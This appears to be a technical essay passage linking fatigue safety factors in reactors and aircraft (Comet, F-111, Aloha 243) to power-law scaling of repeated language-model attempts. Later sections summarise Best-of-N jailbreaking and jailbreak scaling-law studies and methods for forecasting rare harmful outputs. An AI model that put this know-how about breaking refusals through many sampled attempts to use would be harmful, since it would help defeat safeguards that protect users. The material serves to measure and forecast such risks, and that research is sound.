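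A hand calculation for stainless steel gives a factor of 11.7, close to Chopra and Shack's 11.6. They treated each range as the middle 90% of a log-normal distribution, so the centres of the ranges for size, surface and loading are about 1.30, 2.65 and 1.55. These multiply to 5.3 (the simulation gave 5.6). The base-10 logarithm of life varied between batches with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the uncertainty in the other effects raises this to 0.21. A point 1.645 standard deviations below the centre is lower by a further factor of 2.2, and 5.3 × 2.2 is 11.7.

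On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the factor accounts for machined surfaces being rougher than polished ones, a difference expected in every part. For this reason, a 2014 draft of the revised NRC report says that the 2 and the 20 "are not considered to be safety margins." By the 2007 estimate, the Code's factor of 20 leaves a 1.7-fold reserve beyond what 95% of parts need. New simulations for the 2014 draft suggested a factor of 10, but the draft kept 12 pending confirmation from more fatigue data.

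### What happened when engineers tested real pipes

Whole components often lasted much longer in tests than the Code predicted. The NRC study reviews results in which piping elbows and tees lasted 40 to 2,500 times their design life, and welds around the pipe lasted 6 to 128 times theirs. Much of this margin comes from the rules for calculating stress, and comparatively little from the factor of 20. For reactor nozzles, Deardorff and Smith estimated the combined margin at 60 to 90, mostly because designers assume harsher temperature and pressure changes than a plant experiences. Hot reactor water would reduce the margin to between 12 and 20. The Code also allows more exact stress analysis and monitoring of actual loads, so a plant owner can use up this margin without changing the factors of 2 and 20.

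Other tests had worse results. Southwest Research Institute cycled steel vessels 0.91 m in diameter, and cracks 5 mm deep appeared at less than twice the design life. Oak Ridge National Laboratory bent stainless-steel pipe from a reactor at the Savannah River site. Two of its welds, one with a known flaw, cracked through the 12.7 mm wall in a sixth or a seventh of the life on the design curve. If the factor of 20 set the curve at that load, those welds lasted less than a hundredth as long as an average polished specimen.

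The fitted curve for stainless steel was also wrong at strain amplitudes below 0.5%, where specimens failed much sooner than the ASME mean curve predicted. The Code later adopted a new curve. The earlier tests were also done in air, but the inside of a reactor pipe is in contact with hot water. In *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials*, Chopra and Stevens (2018) estimate that the water can shorten fatigue life by a factor of up to about 12 for stainless steel and 17 for carbon and low-alloy steels. A factor of 17 would use up almost all of the safety factor of 20, leaving little to allow for a rough surface.

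EPRI, the industry's research body, argued that the factor of 20 already covered moderate water effects on carbon and low-alloy steels, up to a factor of 3. For new reactors, the NRC preferred to correct for water separately, with a factor that depends on temperature, strain rate and oxygen. It judged existing reactors satisfactory because of the other conservative assumptions in their design. The separate correction is easier to check against tests. When laboratory tests copied plant conditions, the predicted lives were within a factor of two of the measured ones.

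### Safe life and the Comet

Operators retire a safe-life part at a fixed age, whether or not it has cracked. A landing gear manufacturer sets that age by testing a complete gear under loads that imitate service and dividing the tested life by a scatter factor. With a factor of 4, a gear must last 80,000 landings in the test to be approved for 20,000 in service. The typical gear is therefore scrapped with about three-quarters of its life unused.

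The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, showed that tests can mislead. De Havilland had tested a section of the cabin, and it lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples after 900, a twentieth of the test figure. The two crashes killed 56 people.

Investigators at Farnborough put a third Comet into a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin. Water is nearly incompressible, so the cabin could burst without exploding. It failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including the 1,230 the aircraft had actually flown. The Court of Inquiry attributed the difference from de Havilland's result to an earlier strength test, in which the company had raised the pressure in the same test section to twice the working value. This stretched the metal at the most highly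 stressed points, such as the corners of the windows. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed these points back, leaving them in compression. Each later cycle then put less tension on them, and cracks took much longer to form. No Comet in service had been overloaded this much.

A scatter factor of 4 on the company's test would have allowed 4,500 flights, and a factor of 10 would have allowed 1,800, but both aircraft crashed before reaching even the lower limit. Applying the factor of 4 to the Farnborough result gives 765 flights, which would have grounded both aircraft in time. The factor was large enough to cover the scatter between Comets, but not the difference between a Comet and the test section. Manufacturers now normally use separate airframes for strength and fatigue tests.

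In 1956, US regulators began allowing designers to use fail-safe design as an alternative to safe life. A fail-safe structure has several load paths, and if one member breaks, the others must carry the load until the break is found.

### The F-111 and the assumption of a crack

On 22 December 1969, an F-111 lost its left wing over Nevada, and both crew members died. The crash brought fracture analysis into aircraft design. The aircraft had flown for only about 100 hours, a small fraction of its intended life. The steel fitting on which the wing pivoted had a manufacturing flaw, roughly 6 mm deep, that the factory's inspectors had missed. Fatigue lengthened the flaw by well under a millimetre before the fitting broke.

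The safe-life method did not account for an aircraft like this one. It is based on the lives of sound parts and how much they scatter, with an allowance for the weakest. A part that leaves the factory with a crack belongs to a different population, with a much shorter mean life. As the growth calculation with Paris's law showed, the time a crack takes to become critical depends largely on its starting length, and a flaw of several millimetres in very strong steel may already be close to its critical length.

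According to Schütz, the Air Force's structural specifications changed completely after the accident. From 1974 they required designers to assume that every critical place had a flaw from the first flight, typically a 1.27 mm crack at the edge of a fastener hole. Under this approach, called damage tolerance, designers had to show that the crack would not become critical before an inspection found it or the aircraft reached the end of its life.

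The Air Force tested the F-111s already built by cooling each aircraft to about −40 °C, where the steel is more brittle, and loading the wings heavily. A wing with a dangerous flaw would break on the ground, so a wing that survived could have only a small flaw. Suppose the toughness is 50 MPa√m in the cold and 70 MPa√m in flight, and the test applies the highest stress expected in service. The critical crack length varies with the square of the toughness, so any crack that survives the test must grow to almost twice its length before it can break the wing in flight. Paris's law then gives the number of flights until the next test is due.

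The civil rules followed in 1978. Under section 25.571 of the US regulations for large transport aircraft, manufacturers must evaluate damage tolerance and use the results to set inspections. A cracked structure must still carry the highest loads expected in service. For certain structures, the timing of the first inspection must be based on a crack-growth calculation or test that starts with the largest flaw likely to result from manufacture or service. Manufacturers may use safe life only where damage tolerance is impractical, and they must then apply "appropriate" scatter factors.

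Landing gear is the usual example of a part whose cracks are hard to find in time. In a steel with a toughness of 60 MPa√m under a stress of 1,000 MPa, the simplest formula gives a critical half-length of about 1.1 mm for a central crack. An inspector is unlikely to find such a crack reliably, let alone early enough to act.

### What an inspection adds

In the growth example for Paris's law, at a stress range of 100 MPa, the crack took about 281,000 cycles to grow from 5 mm to its final length of 25 mm. If inspectors can find a 5 mm crack, an inspection every 140,000 cycles gives them two chances to catch it before it reaches 25 mm. If each inspection independently has a 90% chance of finding the crack, the chance that both miss it is 1%.

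Under the schedule in this example, doubling the smallest detectable crack raises the chance of a miss slightly more than doubling the growth rate does. If the crack grows twice as fast as the fitted law predicts, one inspection still falls within the window and the chance of a miss rises to about 10%. If inspectors can find only cracks longer than 10 mm, the window shrinks to 132,000 cycles. Some cracks would then grow from undetectable to critical between inspections, and the overall chance of a miss would be about 15%.

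The weak assumption is that the inspections are independent. If sealant covers a crack, the second inspector will miss it for the same reason as the first. The chance of finding a crack also rises as it lengthens, rather than staying at nine out of ten.

An inspection checks the individual aircraft, whereas a scatter factor relies on data from other aircraft. Inspection can therefore reveal a cracked part that the designer's assumptions had ruled out, if someone looks in the right place. It also allows a good part to stay in service instead of being scrapped at a quarter of its life.

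### Aloha flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 flying from Hilo to Honolulu lost about 18 feet (5.5 m) of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. The crew landed on Maui. One flight attendant was swept out and lost, and eight people were seriously injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*.

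MiGFlug's *Aloha 243* gives the aircraft's age as 35,496 hours and 89,680 flights, or about 24 minutes per flight. Boeing had designed the 737 for 51,000 hours and 75,000 flights, so the aircraft had used 70% of its design life in hours but 120% in pressure cycles, which load the cabin skin.

The cracks were in a lap joint, where rivets and adhesive hold together two overlapping sheets of the skin. The adhesive had failed, so the rivets carried the load, and small cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* explains that the design should have limited any tear to less than two frame spacings, about 40 inches (1 m), but that the designers had not considered cracks at many sites at once.

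A rough calculation shows that small cracks at many rivet holes can be dangerous even when the same cracks at one hole would be harmless. Suppose an aircraft skin is under a stress of 100 MPa and has rivet holes 4 mm across and 25 mm apart. If a single hole has a 7 mm crack on each side, the damage is 18 mm from tip to tip and K is about 17 MPa√m, which is harmless in an aircraft alloy. If every hole in the row has the same cracks, only 7 mm of metal remains out of each 25 mm. The average stress in that metal is about 360 MPa, enough to make a common skin alloy yield, and the row can then tear open from hole to hole.

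The growth law was not at fault here, because even an analyst with perfect values of C and m could have calculated too long an inspection interval by assuming a single crack. The accident also showed the limits of inspection. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the failed adhesive and the fatigue damage. The Flight Safety Foundation lists the aviation regulator's failure to evaluate that programme properly as a contributing factor. One passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but had not mentioned it.

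In 1998 the US regulator began to require evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that this kind of widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's design life. A 2010 rule also requires manufacturers to set a limit of validity for each aircraft type, which is the number of flights or hours up to which the test evidence supports the maintenance programme. An airline may not fly an aircraft beyond the limit unless the manufacturer or another applicant produces evidence for a higher one. Extrapolating a fitted curve past the tests is not enough.

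### Safety factors or probabilities?

A safety factor is easy to apply but hard to interpret. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats it as the ratio of strength to load, both of which are uncertain. It argues that a single value marks only the middle of a distribution, and that engineers should use the probability of failure instead.

Two parts with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failure, because the factor doesn't account for scatter in strength and load. Suppose two parts each have an average strength of 200 units and an average load of 100, giving both a factor of 2, and that strength and load vary normally and independently. In the first part, their standard deviations are 10 and 5, so the average strength exceeds the average load by about nine standard deviations of the difference. In the second, both standard deviations are 30, so the gap is only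 2.4 standard deviations of the difference, and about 1 in 110 such parts will fail.

Probabilities also help a designer choose between improvements. For the second part, raising the average strength by 10% would reduce the failure rate from 0.92% to 0.23%. Halving the variation in the load would reduce it to 0.14%, perhaps at less cost.

For the first part, the same calculation gives a failure probability of about 2 in 10^19. No test programme could support a number that small, and the real danger would come from something outside the model, such as a wrong batch of steel. Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that safe design has to reduce the probabilities engineers can estimate and also cope with hazards whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. A large factor gives some protection against both, since extra metal helps with an unexpected load whether or not anyone had calculated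 its likelihood.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. They consider probabilistic analysis most useful for setting priorities and judging the effects of safety measures, but think that in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, see safety factors as a way to make decisions from incomplete data. On their account, a factor rule lets an engineer act when more study is impossible or unwelcome, but following the rule does not make the decision right. They think its simplicity is part of its appeal.

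The NRC's proposal of 12 fits the view that the two methods work together. Chopra and Shack chose a probability of 95%, which they admitted was "somewhat arbitrary", then calculated the factor that would achieve it and gave designers that single number. Critics can use the same calculation to see the effect of a different choice. With Chopra and Shack's stainless-steel figures, covering 99.9% of parts would take a factor of about 23, slightly more than the original 20.

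### How much trust rests on the margin?

For some errors, the safety margin provides most of the protection and the exact form of the curve hardly matters. For example, testing ten specimens gives the mean life to within about 20%, and a scatter factor of 4 covers an error of that size with little change in risk.

A safety factor on life may be too small to cover the error from a wrong slope. An engineer who applied the slope for smooth steel to a welded frame at half the test stress, as in the earlier example, would predict a life 128 times too long. Dividing that prediction by the ASME's factor of 20 would still leave the permitted life more than six times the average real one. The Comet's test section overstated the aircraft's life by a factor of 14 to 20. For the F-111, a factor on the life of a sound part would have helped only if it was large enough to ground the aircraft almost at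 once.

After the Comet, F-111 and Aloha accidents, regulators added conditions for designers to consider, respectively a broken member, a manufacturing flaw, and cracks at many holes. A larger scatter factor was not the main remedy in any of these cases. Schijve notes that fatigue predictions in general involve many steps, each with its own plausible assumptions, and warns that a designer "cannot simply rely on the validity of equations".

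The size of a margin also depends on test data. The factor of 4 follows from s = 0.2, which is credible for steel because laboratories have measured many batches. Chopra and Shack had 51 data sets for stainless steel in air alone. An engineer with four specimens of a new material and no earlier results could apply the same factor, but would have little idea whether the chance of early failure was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20.

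## Why do neural network failures over repeated attempts look like a power law?

In fatigue design, a scatter factor allows for the differences between parts that an average life hides. When a language model makes many attempts at each item in a test set, the differences between items produce the power law. On any one item, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law. The power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes, appears only when researchers average over items that range from easy to nearly impossible.

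### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

A language model writes an answer by choosing each piece of text at random from a list of likely continuations, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in several sets of mathematics and programming problems, and measured the share of problems solved at least once. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, the share on 128 mathematics problems was 82.9% after 100 attempts per problem and 98.4%, or all but two problems, after 10,000.

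This measure counts a problem as solved even if 9,999 of the attempts were wrong. When Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer per problem, by majority vote or with an automatic scorer, the largest gain over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The curve therefore describes what a model can achieve when someone can recognise a right answer among its attempts.

Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula that now usually takes the form

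−log s = a·k^(−b),

where s is the average success rate over the set after k attempts, and a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems. At one attempt the right-hand side is just a. After many attempts s is close to 1, and −log s is then almost equal to 1 − s, the share of problems still unsolved. The formula thus describes a power-law decline in failure.

The fit is good but not exact. For Pythia 160M, a small research model, a fit to the mathematics results gives a = 6.591 and b = 0.280. It predicts a success rate of 0.14% at one attempt, where the measured rate was 0.27%, and 61% at 10,000 attempts, where the measured rate was 57%. The exponent b rose with model size, from 0.19 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 0.37 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Halving −log s takes 36 times as many attempts with the smallest model and 6.5 times as many with the largest. Llama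 3 8B Instruct departed clearly from the formula on problems that required a formal proof.

Hughes and colleagues reported the same pattern in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) for requests that developers train their models to refuse. In that setting, an attempt that succeeds in drawing out a forbidden answer is a failure of the system. Fits to the results for six commercial models gave exponents between 0.26 and 0.49.

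### An exponential on every item

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, explains why these curves are surprising. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, that is 35% after 10 attempts and about 0.003% after 100. The chance of failure on any single problem therefore falls exponentially with k, not as a power law.

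Now suppose the set contains many problems whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure after k attempts is

∫(1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. After 100 attempts it is 1/101, or nearly 1%, which is more than 300 times the figure for the problem with p = 0.1. Each further tenfold increase in attempts cuts it by a factor of ten, so on logarithmic axes it approaches a straight line with a slope of −1.

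| Attempts | One problem, p = 0.1 | Rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Rates spread evenly from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0099 | 0.0036 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.0010 | 0.00000004 |

Nearly all of the remaining failure comes from a few problems. When the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the hardest 1% of problems account for 64% of the average failure after 100 attempts, and the hardest 5% account for more than 99%. The last column of the table shows the average failure without the hardest 1%. Removing those problems barely changes the average at 10 attempts and lowers it by less than a factor of three at 100, but lowers it by a factor of more than 20,000 at 1,000 attempts.

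Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted each problem separately, and every curve fell exponentially. This was a weak test because they computed each curve from the number of successes among all the attempts at that problem, with a formula that ignores the order of the attempts. Such a formula gives a nearly exponential curve whatever the data.

### The tail near zero

After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved every problem with a success rate well above 1/k, and has probably solved few of those with a rate well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore roughly the share of problems with a rate below 1/k. If the share with a rate below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b).

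Schaeffer and colleagues proved an exact version of this. If the density of problems with success rate p behaves like C·p^(b−1) as p approaches zero, then at large k

−log s ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which for a given b is just a number. They also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in k with exponent b requires a density of that form near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a separate derivation of the step from the density to the power law.

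When the exponent b is below 1, the problems' success rates are concentrated near zero. With b = 0.37, as for the largest Pythia model, 43% of the problems with a success rate below 1 in 100 also have a rate below 1 in 1,000, and 18% have one below 1 in 10,000. If the rates were evenly spread, those shares would be 10% and 1%.

When a neural network makes repeated attempts, no individual item follows a power law, and the spread between items determines the exponent. In the fibre-bundle model of Basquin's law, by contrast, the spread between fibres changes only the constant in front of the power law.

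The theorem also explains an exception. Hughes and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct's rate of forbidden answers rose faster than any power law would allow. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, every request succeeded within the limit of 10,000 attempts, so the set had no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the average rise.

The power law can fail even when a set has no hardest item and success rates come arbitrarily close to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that if items with success rates near zero are rare enough, the average failure falls faster than any power of k. The curve's shape at large k depends on how quickly items become rarer as success rates approach zero, the part of the distribution that a short test measures worst.

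### Fitting the curve from few attempts

An item with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. If it shows none, its results are identical to those of an unsolved item with a rate of 1 in a million, or one the model can never solve. Fatigue engineers have the same difficulty with run-outs, which are specimens that have not failed when the test ends.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual way of fitting the curve, which is to compute the average success at each number of attempts and draw a straight line through the results on logarithmic axes. This method ignores that the averages at, for example, 10 and 11 attempts come from the same data, and that some averages are more uncertain than others. More seriously, some problem sets may not follow a power law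 at all, and those that do may follow it only at large numbers of attempts.

They give an example in which the average failure is the sum of two power laws. To put numbers on it, suppose that the average failure is

0.5/k + 0.01/k^0.2.

The first term might come from a large group of moderately hard problems and the second from a few very hard ones. The first term dominates between 1 and 10 attempts, and a straight line through those two points has a slope of −0.96. Extending the line to 10,000 attempts gives an average failure of 0.00008. The true value is 0.0016, more than 20 times as high, because nearly all of the failure there comes from the second term.

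Kazdan and colleagues therefore fit the distribution of success rates directly. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable constants, and choose the constants that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. The method allows a different number of attempts for each item, so an experimenter can use most of them on the hardest items. An easy item will almost certainly produce a success within 100 attempts, whether its success rate is 0.25 or 0.75. In their tests, with 10,000 attempts in total for a whole set, the forecasts were much closer than those of earlier methods to results from 10,000 attempts on every item.

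Schaeffer and colleagues had found a similar advantage on artificial data with a known exponent. Estimating the exponent from a fitted distribution gave about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line method.

The density of a beta distribution is roughly proportional to a power of p near zero, so anyone who fits one assumes that the curve becomes a power law at large k. A good fit at moderate k doesn't show that it will.

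### Does the line stay straight?

Two papers from 2026 dispute that the power law holds at large numbers of attempts. Both use data on attempts to get forbidden answers from a model, where an attempt fails if the model gives a safe reply.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider the highest chance of a failed attempt that any item in the population approaches. They write this limit as e^(−μ), and under an assumption about how many items lie close to it they derive

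average failure ≈ c·Γ(ν + 1)·e^(−μk)·k^(−ν),

where c and ν describe how the items crowd towards the limit. If some items come arbitrarily close to certain failure, μ is zero, the exponential factor disappears, and a power law remains. If even the most resistant item gives way now and then, μ is above zero and the exponential eventually takes over.

The set in the table with no success rate below 0.01 is an example of this, with μ close to 0.01. The exponential factor is still 0.90 at 10 attempts and 0.37 at 100, so the curve looks like a power law at first, but by 1,000 attempts the factor is about 0.00005.

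In these experiments, one commercial model's results stayed close to a straight line under conditions in which those of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, bent sharply downwards. The typical chance that the small model's attempt would fail was close to 1 in one condition and about 0.9 in the other, where the curve bent.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. Biroli assumes that the logarithms of the items' success rates follow a bell curve, as engineers usually assume for the logarithms of fatigue lives. As the success rate p approaches zero, this distribution thins out faster than any power of p. On logarithmic axes, the curve of average failure is therefore never exactly straight, and its local exponent (the slope at a given number of attempts, with the sign reversed) keeps rising slowly. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at 2 attempts to above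 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, one of the five open models in the study, the fitted bell curve is centred on a success rate of 1.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 in base-10 logarithms. The standard deviation for the lives of steel specimens is usually between 0.1 and 0.2, so the items vary far more than the specimens do. Biroli's formula then gives a local exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000, and an average failure rate of about 37% at 100 attempts and 0.4% at 10,000. A power law that kept the exponent from 100 attempts would predict nearly 4% at 10,000, about nine times the formula's figure.

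Biroli also explains the exponential break differently. Any real test set is finite, so one item is the hardest. Once there are enough attempts for the model to give way on nearly all the others, the average failure rate is that item's failure rate divided by the number of items, which falls exponentially with further attempts. In the data for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, this began at around 100 attempts, and the local exponent then rose from about 2 to about 100. The break came from the limited number of hard items in the test set, not from a change in the model's behaviour.

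If this account is right, the break should move to a larger number of attempts as the set grows. Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of the 400 items, and the break did move. If success rates had a true lower limit, the break would eventually stop moving as items were added. The same test could be applied to the Llama 3 8B Instruct results of Hughes and colleagues, where every request succeeded within the attempt limit but a larger set might have contained harder requests.

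The subsets do not show that Halder and colleagues are wrong about their own data. If success rates in one condition cluster around 0.1, the limit could be an accident of sample size only if a set of a few hundred items happened to include none of the much harder ones. A power law, a slowly bending curve and an exponential could each be right for some combination of model, items and conditions. Deciding between them requires both larger sets and more attempts.

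### Predicting 10,000 attempts from 100

The strongest evidence for the bending curve is that it predicted results outside the range of the fit. Biroli fitted the full model's five parameters to results for up to 100 attempts and compared the predictions with a separate run of 10,000 attempts. The parameters are the average and spread of the items' basic resistance, the average and spread of their sensitivity to variation between attempts, and the correlation between resistance and sensitivity. Only two combinations of these, the centre and width of the bell curve, affect how the results depend on the number of attempts.

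Beyond the fitted range, the predicted average failure was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both the 3-billion and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. A beta-distribution method from Feng and colleagues was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. A plain power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on how strictly Biroli counted a forbidden answer. The model fitted to half of the items also predicted the results for the other half.

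The step from 100 to 10,000 attempts was smaller than it sounds, because Biroli repeated each of the 100 attempts 300 times. The fit therefore used 30,000 answers per item, more than the 10,000 in the run it predicted. Repeats of the same attempt tend to give similar answers, which carry less information than independent ones, but the fit was still based on far more information than 100 answers would provide.

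Biroli also treated unbroken items the way fatigue engineers treat run-outs, recording their success rates as below what the test could detect. Leaving those items out would have raised the success rate at the centre of the bell curve from 6% to 13%, making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct look about twice as easy to break.

All five models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and all the main results come from a single collection of items. One automatic judge flagged 4.4% of the answers as forbidden, while another flagged 0.3% of the same answers. In a check by human readers, 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. The bending shape appeared with both judges, but the fitted constants differed.

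### What kind of mechanism is this?

The statistical account partly meets the test for a mechanism. It explains why an average over items can follow a power law when no single item does. It also implies that the power law should end if there are too few hard items, if the success rates have a lower limit, or if the set is too small to contain the next harder item. An analyst can check these conditions by examining the success rates.

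The theorem traces the curve's exponent of 0.37 to a tail with the same exponent in the distribution of success rates, but it does not explain why the tail has that exponent. The explanation has to come from measurement. Dimensional analysis similarly left Paris's exponent open.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons why such tails might be common: people who design test sets deliberately include problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern such as a power law than a curve without one. If either is right, the exponent partly reflects human choices, not only the network's behaviour. Adding or removing hard problems can change it without any change to the model. Paris's exponent can also change with the size of the specimen, but the metal's atoms are not selected for a spread of difficulty as test problems are.

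*DecompRL* (2026) offers another statistical interpretation of the formula. A problem might be difficult in several independent ways, with the greatest difficulty determining how many attempts it takes. Under suitable assumptions, this gives the fitted formula at every number of attempts k, whereas the theorem about the tail applies only at large k. The two explanations agree at large k, so the shape of the curve there can't distinguish them. The separate difficulties are an interpretation, and the paper does not measure them.

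Biroli offers a more physical explanation, drawn from the physics of glasses, in which each item is a barrier that the model must cross before it gives a forbidden answer. Measurements inside the networks give this picture some support. But the forecast for a large number of attempts needs only the centre and width of the bell curve, so it would work equally well if the barriers were merely a convenient description.

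All of these accounts assume that attempts do not change the network, so its chance of solving a given problem stays the same. By contrast, each cycle in a fatigue test can lengthen a crack, so a part that has survived many cycles is usually closer to failure. The network's success rate on the remaining problems falls because the easier ones get solved first. Someone who saw only the totals might think that the model was getting worse. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a randomly chosen problem has a 50% chance of being solved on the first attempt, but after 100 failures the chance on the next attempt is 1 in 102.

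The formulas should therefore not be used for a system that learns from its earlier attempts, such as one that reads an error message and corrects its program. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods.

The average also doesn't show why a particular problem goes unsolved. In the work of Brown and colleagues, Llama 3 70B Instruct solved 127 of 128 school-level word problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. The remaining problem was about losses on three horse races, and its answer key was wrong, giving an average loss of $3 instead of $3.50. In a set of 128, a problem the model can never get "right" keeps the average failure rate from falling below 1/128, or 0.78%, however many attempts it makes. A fitted power law has no such floor, and a statistician who saw only the counts would treat the problem as extremely hard.

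The Pythia models are another example of this gap. None of them solved any problem in a set of programming contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Their success rates might be 1 in 100,000, in which case more attempts would eventually produce solutions, or so low that no practical number of attempts would. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. One could test this by training a similar model on more code, but nobody could have inferred it from a curve fitted to the counts.

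## Can rare failures at deployment be forecast from a small test?

The curves for repeated attempts describe a fixed set of items. A developer about to release a language model has a different problem. A safety test contains hundreds or thousands of queries, but users will send billions, most of which no tester has tried. Suppose one query in a million produces a forbidden answer. A test of 1,000 random queries would have a 99.9% chance of including no such query, while a billion user queries would include about 1,000.

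Counting failures does not help when a small test produces none. The developer needs a quantity that varies between queries even when none fails, and a way to estimate its maximum over many more queries. Metallurgists faced a similar problem earlier with flaws in steel.

### The largest inclusion in a piece of steel

In hard steels, fatigue cracks often begin at inclusions, which are small non-metallic particles left over from steelmaking. Murakami (1994), in *Inclusion Rating by Statistics of Extreme Values*, gives a formula for the fatigue limit of a steel with an inclusion just touching the surface, the most harmful position:

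σw = 1.41·(Hv + 120)/(√area)^(1/6).

Here σw is a stress amplitude in MPa, Hv is the hardness of the steel, and √area is the square root of the inclusion's projected area, in micrometres. The largest inclusion in a batch of parts therefore sets a lower limit on their strength, but a manufacturer cannot cut up every part to look for it.

Instead, a laboratory polishes a section of the steel and examines many areas of equal size under a microscope. In each area it measures only the largest inclusion. It then sorts the n measurements from smallest to largest and gives the j-th one the value

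y = −ln(−ln(j/(n + 1))).

When the laboratory plots the sizes against y, they fall close to a straight line. To estimate the largest inclusion to expect in a region T times the size of one area, the laboratory reads the inclusion size from the line where y is about ln T. Each tenfold increase in the region therefore adds the same amount to the estimated inclusion size.

The double logarithm comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with largest and smallest values. The average of many independent measurements usually tends towards a bell curve. The largest of many measurements, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three families of curves. Measurements with a hard upper limit typically lead to one family, and those with a power-law tail lead to another. If the tail thins out roughly exponentially, the largest value follows the Gumbel distribution, in which the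 chance that it is below x is

exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the position of the curve and β its spread. Taking −ln(−ln) of this chance leaves (x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

Murakami's example uses the inclusions where fracture began in 34 specimens of a tool steel. The line gave 138 micrometres as the largest inclusion to expect in 100 specimens, and the lower limit on strength that he calculated from this size agreed well with the tests. The forecast extended the data only threefold. Errors in the size also have little effect on the strength, which depends on the sixth root of the size, so an inclusion twice as large as the forecast lowers the fatigue limit by only 11%.

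### Searching for rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two ways of estimating the probability of an output too rare to observe. They used language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial ones, and drew inputs at random from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They picked tokens for which this event had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs.

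Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the output is common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. The other method fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates into its tail. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate. But importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the rare output, so Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation.

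### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extrapolation to commercial models. A query that has drawn 99 refusals may still draw a harmful answer on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability p of a query as the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. They convert each p to a score,

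ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. A p of one in a million gives −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, and one half gives 0.37. The score can take any value, so any forecast of it converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Next they keep the ten highest scores. In a test of m queries, about i/(m + 1) of all possible queries should score above the i-th highest. Writing S for this share, they fit a straight line by least squares:

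log S = a·ψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. For a deployment of n queries, they want the score Q that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

log(1/n) = a·Q + b.

The left side equals −log n, so

Q = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast of the highest probability is exp(−e^(−Q)). The paper prints the formula for Q with −b in place of +b, which does not follow from the line before it.

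Suppose the line from a test of 1,000 queries passes through a probability of one in a million at S = 1/100 and one in 10,000 at S = 1/1,000. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.5.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability on the line |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

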